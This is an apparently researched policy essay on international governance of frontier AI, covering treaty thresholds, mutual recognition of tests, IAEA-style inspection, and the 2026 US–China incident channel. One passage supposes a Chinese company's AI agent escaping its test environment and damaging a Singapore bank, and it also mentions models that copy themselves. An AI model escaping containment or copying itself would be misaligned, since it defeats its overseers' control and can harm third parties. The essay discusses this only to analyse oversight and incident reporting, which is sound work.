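A floor like Basel's needs a number that everyone calculates the same way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban AI training above fixed limits. It defends numerical limits on the grounds that treaties commonly use them to prevent disputes over wording. Basel suggests that disputes would instead arise over counting, such as whether a developer must include the compute used to train an older model that taught the new one.

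Peer pressure might help with enforcement. Under the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), countries agree on common standards against money laundering and review one another's compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests this approach could harmonise national rules on cloud computing without a formal treaty. The main limitation, it notes, is that financial rules work through banks, while a developer can train a model on its own computers without an intermediary.

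Notified differences would require the least of countries, which would agree on a reference text and then declare where their own rules depart from it. A developer or foreign regulator would then at least know what a national approval means. The United States would be a difficult case because it has not published its threshold for national security risk and would have to reveal something about it. Differences in legal form also make comparison harder. Schwab and colleagues found that Peru, Chile, France, Germany and Singapore write their AI prohibitions only as absolute bans, whereas other countries allow some of the same conduct under conditions.

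Outsiders could do part of this work without waiting for governments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes "crosswalks", guides that match the requirements of one set of rules to those of another. They would save companies some duplicated effort but would not make a careless country stricter.

### Could countries challenge an AI rule that is too strict?

A version of the food rules for AI would let each country be stricter than a common standard if it could justify doing so. The rules would have to cover governments that withhold a model as well as governments that keep foreign models out. In June, such rules could have required the US government to explain to allied governments its order against Anthropic's models, and to review the order as new evidence arrived. The government did lift the order within 18 days, but without publishing its evidence.

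The hormones case suggests that a tribunal would be too slow for such emergencies, since the final ruling came about two years after the complaint. The tribunal might also demand evidence about a new danger that nobody can yet supply, although a provision for temporary measures would help. Governments would insist on exceptions for national security. WTO rules already contain such an exception, and the Chicago Convention does not restrict a country that is at war or has declared a national emergency. This design would therefore work better against ordinary protectionism, such as a test that only foreign models fail.

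### Would mutual recognition work?

Large developers have an interest in mutual recognition because it would spare them repeated tests. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes that governments recognise one another's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. It also recommends joint testing exercises and compatible qualifications for evaluators. The food agreement has a similar rule, under which the exporting country must show that its measures achieve the importing country's chosen level of protection, and must allow inspections.

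National accreditation bodies, which decide whether a laboratory is competent, already recognise one another through international networks, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* counts membership of these networks when scoring countries. But accreditation shows only that a laboratory works properly, and the harder question for AI is whether the test measures the danger.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites independent checks and mandatory incident reporting in other industries as useful examples, but considers aviation an imperfect comparison. AI capabilities change quickly, and experts disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness. An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, with regulators reviewing each major change, whereas a developer may update an AI model within weeks or connect it to new tools. A recognised approval would therefore have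 to expire quickly or specify which changes require a new test.

The 737 MAX also shows the risk of relying on one country's regulator, which matters for AI because most frontier developers are American. If every country relied on American testers, a mistake or political pressure in Washington would affect them all. A second government should be able to repeat the most important tests, so it would need access to the model.

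Countries can accept one another's test results without recognising one another's approvals. Chemicals regulators do this under a 1981 OECD agreement. A member must accept safety data from another member's laboratory if the laboratory followed the agreed test methods and quality rules, but it decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. The same arrangement would suit tests of AI models' hacking ability, the area closest to having a shared test method. It would require trustworthy laboratories and a common test, but no agreement on acceptable harm and no penalty for a country that sets a different threshold. Because each country would still decide for itself, the arrangement would not stop a host country from approving a dangerous model.

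*Position* (2026) proposes standard labels giving figures about a model that can be compared across countries, while national laws set the thresholds. The suggested figures cover bias, energy use and the origin of data, so the labels would not cover weapons or loss of control unless governments added tests for them.

### Is the IAEA a good model?

Belfield, who proposes an international AI agency, distinguishes two ways to check compliance. ICAO and the FATF assess countries, while the IAEA monitors individual facilities. Assessing countries is cheaper and less intrusive, but it relies on each government to supervise its own companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that some observers want more intrusive oversight, including inspections of large data centres.

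Critics object that countries do not agree on the danger from AI as they did on nuclear weapons, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield replies that testing models will produce the missing evidence of danger, that training a frontier model takes vast amounts of visible equipment and energy, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The second reply is right about training, but it does not address the risk that a thief could copy a finished model, which is impossible with plutonium.

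IAEA inspectors check whether a country's nuclear material is where the country declared it to be, without having to decide how much risk is acceptable. AI inspectors could still borrow this approach by checking whether a company used the amount of compute it declared, or ran the tests and safeguards it promised. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Inspectors under the draft treaty on superintelligence would go much further and check that developers' training code uses only approved methods.

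The bigger problem is who would have to accept inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections are voluntary for the five countries that already had nuclear weapons when governments negotiated it. Nearly all frontier AI developers are in the United States and China, so a similar exemption for the leading AI powers would leave out almost everything that inspectors need to see.

### How fast can the standards change?

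ICAO typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a standard. Banking is slower. The Basel Committee finished its last major reforms in 2017 and first asked countries to apply them by 2022, but Britain has delayed most of them until 2027. Inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991, and the IAEA took about six years to agree on stronger inspection powers, which each country then had to accept separately. Governments can move much faster after a shock. They adopted the treaty on notifying nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl.

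Taking two years to set a standard would be too slow for most AI thresholds. If training efficiency tripled each year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's policy, developers could reach the same ability with a ninth of the compute by the time the standard was ready. The hacking test that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July was probably out of date by September.

Aviation partly avoids slow treaty amendments by putting its technical standards in annexes. Amending the Chicago Convention itself requires a two-thirds vote of the assembly and ratification by at least two-thirds of the members. A new standard in an annex takes effect within months of the council's vote unless a majority of members object. An AI agreement could similarly put its test methods and numerical thresholds in an annex and let a technical body update them.

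Countries tolerate this procedure in aviation partly because any of them can opt out of a standard by giving notice that its own practice differs. Opt-outs would be acceptable for AI test methods or reporting formats, but they would defeat the purpose of a minimum standard against engineered pandemics, which has to bind the countries most tempted to opt out. Those countries would probably want a veto over every change.

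## What have governments agreed on frontier AI so far?

Governments have agreed to study frontier AI together and to test some models jointly. The United States and China have also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Most of these agreements are voluntary, and none contains a capability threshold or harm standard for frontier models, so no country has yet needed to demand a veto over one.

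| Agreement | Who takes part | What they promised | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct (2023) | Companies that volunteer | Assess and reduce risks, and report how they do it | None, as each company defines unreasonable risk |
| Council of Europe treaty (2024) | Countries that ratify it | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy | None |
| Network of national AI institutes (2024) | Ten founding members | Test models together and compare methods | None |
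| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 signatories | Broad principles | None |
| UN panel and dialogue (2025) | 40 experts, and all UN members | Yearly scientific reports and meetings | None |
| Delhi summit declaration (2026) | More than 80 countries | Voluntary cooperation | None |
| US–China agreement (September 2026) | Both governments | Hold a dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents | None, and no public definition of an incident |
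| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Both governments, by the US account | Keep people involved in military decisions | "Major" operations, undefined |

Only the Council of Europe's treaty is legally binding. It requires each party to consider banning uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights or democracy, so each country decides which uses to ban.

### The Seoul promise at Paris and Delhi

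Ministers at Seoul aimed to bring proposals on thresholds to the next summit, held nine months later in Paris in February 2025, but the Paris statement contained none. The closest the summit came to proposals was the expert session held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the questions the session left open, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. It also notes that the kinds of threshold have no universally accepted definitions.

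China and India signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The American and British governments had done the most to build institutes for testing frontier models, so a threshold agreed without them would have been hard to check.

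At the Delhi summit in February 2026, the Indian hosts concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI. Both the United States and China supported the declaration. Several leading companies also promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. These commitments are useful, but neither limits what a model may do.

The number of signatories grew from 27 countries and the EU at Seoul to more than 80 countries at Delhi, while thresholds disappeared from the text. They probably disappeared partly because vague texts are easier to sign. The hosts' priorities also changed, and so did the American government. Work on thresholds continued outside these agreements, including in the EU's Code of Practice, which was published five months after Paris and requires companies to define tiers of risk.

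### What the UN and the G7 can decide

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and write reports that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". The panel can therefore describe how much models help novices with biology but cannot recommend a limit. Both bodies cover only non-military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

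The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Each ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The "common baselines" that Guterres requested in November would need a separate agreement.

The panel could still influence thresholds. Governments rely largely on developers for evidence about dangerous abilities, and a body that includes scientists from poorer countries might persuade governments that distrust American companies or testers. But the panel reviews existing research, so it depends on others having access to the models.

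The G7's code of conduct, from October 2023, has eleven actions for companies that develop advanced AI, including testing models before and after release and reporting serious incidents. It covers many of the same dangers as later company frameworks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Since February 2025 the OECD has run a reporting scheme in which companies answer a common questionnaire about how they apply the code. It published about twenty reports in April 2025.

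In its voluntary reporting scheme, the OECD asks companies, among other things, how they define and classify risks, including unreasonable ones. It publishes the answers without auditing them, and two companies can give incompatible answers and both remain in good standing. The scheme makes company practices easier to compare, which would help a regulator preparing to write a threshold, but a careless company can choose not to take part.

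### Do national institutes reach the same finding?

The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its work more accurately, because the network develops tests but does not decide what results are acceptable.

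Its joint exercises have been about methods more than verdicts:

- **November 2024.** The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results.
- **Early 2025.** Members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, from Mandarin to Kiswahili, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human reviewers and the AI models used as graders did not always agree on whether an answer was safe.
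- **July 2025.** Members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. They stated that they were mainly studying how to run such tests, and not how capable the models were.

None of these exercises had two institutes separately judge whether a model was too dangerous to release. The American and British institutes came closer in November 2024, when both tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the American institute used public challenges and the British one used a partly private set, so their scores were not directly comparable. Their July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 was a joint report, so it shows that two allies can agree on a text, but not that each would have reached the same finding alone.

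Two institutes using identical methods could still disagree. A model crosses the hacking threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed if it succeeds even once. If its true success rate is 10%, an institute that runs ten tries has a 65% chance of seeing a success, so two institutes testing separately would reach opposite findings about 45% of the time. With 50 tries each, they would disagree only about 1% of the time. Institutes that want to rely on one another's findings first have to agree on details such as the number of tries, and the network is a sensible place to do that.

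### The US–China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Later that year in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

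Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the proposal. China's commerce ministry called that month's discussions the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

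Putting AI under the trade talks means senior officials meet about it regularly, but a tariff dispute could interrupt discussions about safety.

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what they had agreed. The two texts are similar, as the table shows. The American wording comes from The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

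| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it. This difference matters less than it might seem, as long as officials in both countries remember that an "SI incident" could involve an ordinary chatbot.

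More importantly, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

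If a Chinese company's agent escaped during a test and damaged a bank in Singapore, China would have nothing to report under a narrow reading, because nobody in the United States was hurt. Under a broad reading, China would have to tell its main rival that one of its best models can break out of its test environment. The company might prefer to hide the escape even from its own government. A channel therefore needs domestic rules that require companies to report, and the United States has no federal law requiring developers to do so.

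The channel could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI safety work, relays a Chinese scholar's warning that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If the escaped agent had hit an American power company, an early call from Beijing might have stopped Washington from retaliating. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but said analysts valued the working groups because they might keep disputes from escalating. The two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

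### What November added

In October, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards," according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

Bessent was more modest in a speech on 10 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue carried no commitment to slow AI development.

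Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but did not define them, and the Chinese account does not mention an agreement.

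The next day Bessent told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes narrower versions from the same interview, which cover only "major military actions" or the launch of a major operation. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions, although Xi's general call for human control is consistent with such an agreement.

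Under the "any" wording, a person would have to take part whenever a drone's software selected a target, whereas under the "major" wording, software could probably choose targets by itself once a commander had started the operation. Being "involved" also requires less than having control, since an officer who approves a hundred targets in ten minutes is still involved. The 2024 Lima statement was narrower but clearer, because a decision to use a nuclear weapon is easy to identify.

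Neither the American nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting lists any results from the AI dialogue planned for November, such as a test method, a contact point or a definition of an incident. The United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week, and Bessent argued that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

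### The British and Microsoft plans

In September 2026 the British government committed to work towards standards for frontier AI, but the commitment does not yet set out what developers should do. On 12 October the UK AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry on them. The institute does not seek to make these practices compulsory.

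That choice is understandable for a body that is not a regulator and needs companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models. Practices that several companies already follow would also be easier to turn into law later. But the developers most likely to adopt voluntary practices are probably the ones that are already careful, and an international standard is mainly needed for the others.

Microsoft went further in December. It proposed mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released, and laws that set graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research with little human direction. It also wants governments to discuss banning the most dangerous abilities.

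Microsoft favours legal limits at home but leaves them out of the international part of its plan. Besides the aligned testing and mutual recognition described in the previous section, it proposes that countries use compatible categories for incidents, collect the same basic information about each one, name a national point of contact and rehearse responses to severe cases together. Countries would also agree on when a provider must look more closely at a customer who wants large amounts of compute or access to risky abilities. This would be a shared trigger, but it would apply to customers, not models.

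### A path to common thresholds, or a substitute?

Governments have so far worked on incidents, tests and vocabulary, and have left limits for later, for good reasons. Officials cannot enforce a limit on hacking ability until they agree how to measure it, and the joint exercises revealed disagreements about measurement that a treaty would only have hidden. A government also gives up very little by sharing a test, whereas a limit might stop its own leading company.

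Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes experts who want the Chinese and American talks to be more ambitious. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, but more so in China. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on subjects such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and biosecurity. Brookings considers both goals too ambitious for the next phase. The scholar quoted by aisafetychina likewise calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on testing, joint exercises, shared terminology and communication about incidents.

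The Cold War gives some support to both sides. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads more than tripled in between. The hotline made a crisis less dangerous but did not slow the arms race. The test ban was easier to agree because each side could detect most forbidden explosions with its own instruments, and no equivalent exists for a model running inside a company's data centre.

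The argument that the current work is a substitute rests on what the participants have ruled out. Trump rejects global regulation, Bessent's dialogue does not slow anyone down, and the British institute does not want mandates. Governments can also point to panels and dialogues when critics ask why there are no limits.

The testing work looks like a workable way forward because regulators in any country could use its results, even if governments never agree on a limit. Diplomacy has done much less to bring a common limit closer. The most likely exception is the incident channel, which needs a definition of a serious incident to work well. If the United States and China agreed on a written definition, it would be their first shared threshold for frontier AI, even if crossing it required only a phone call.
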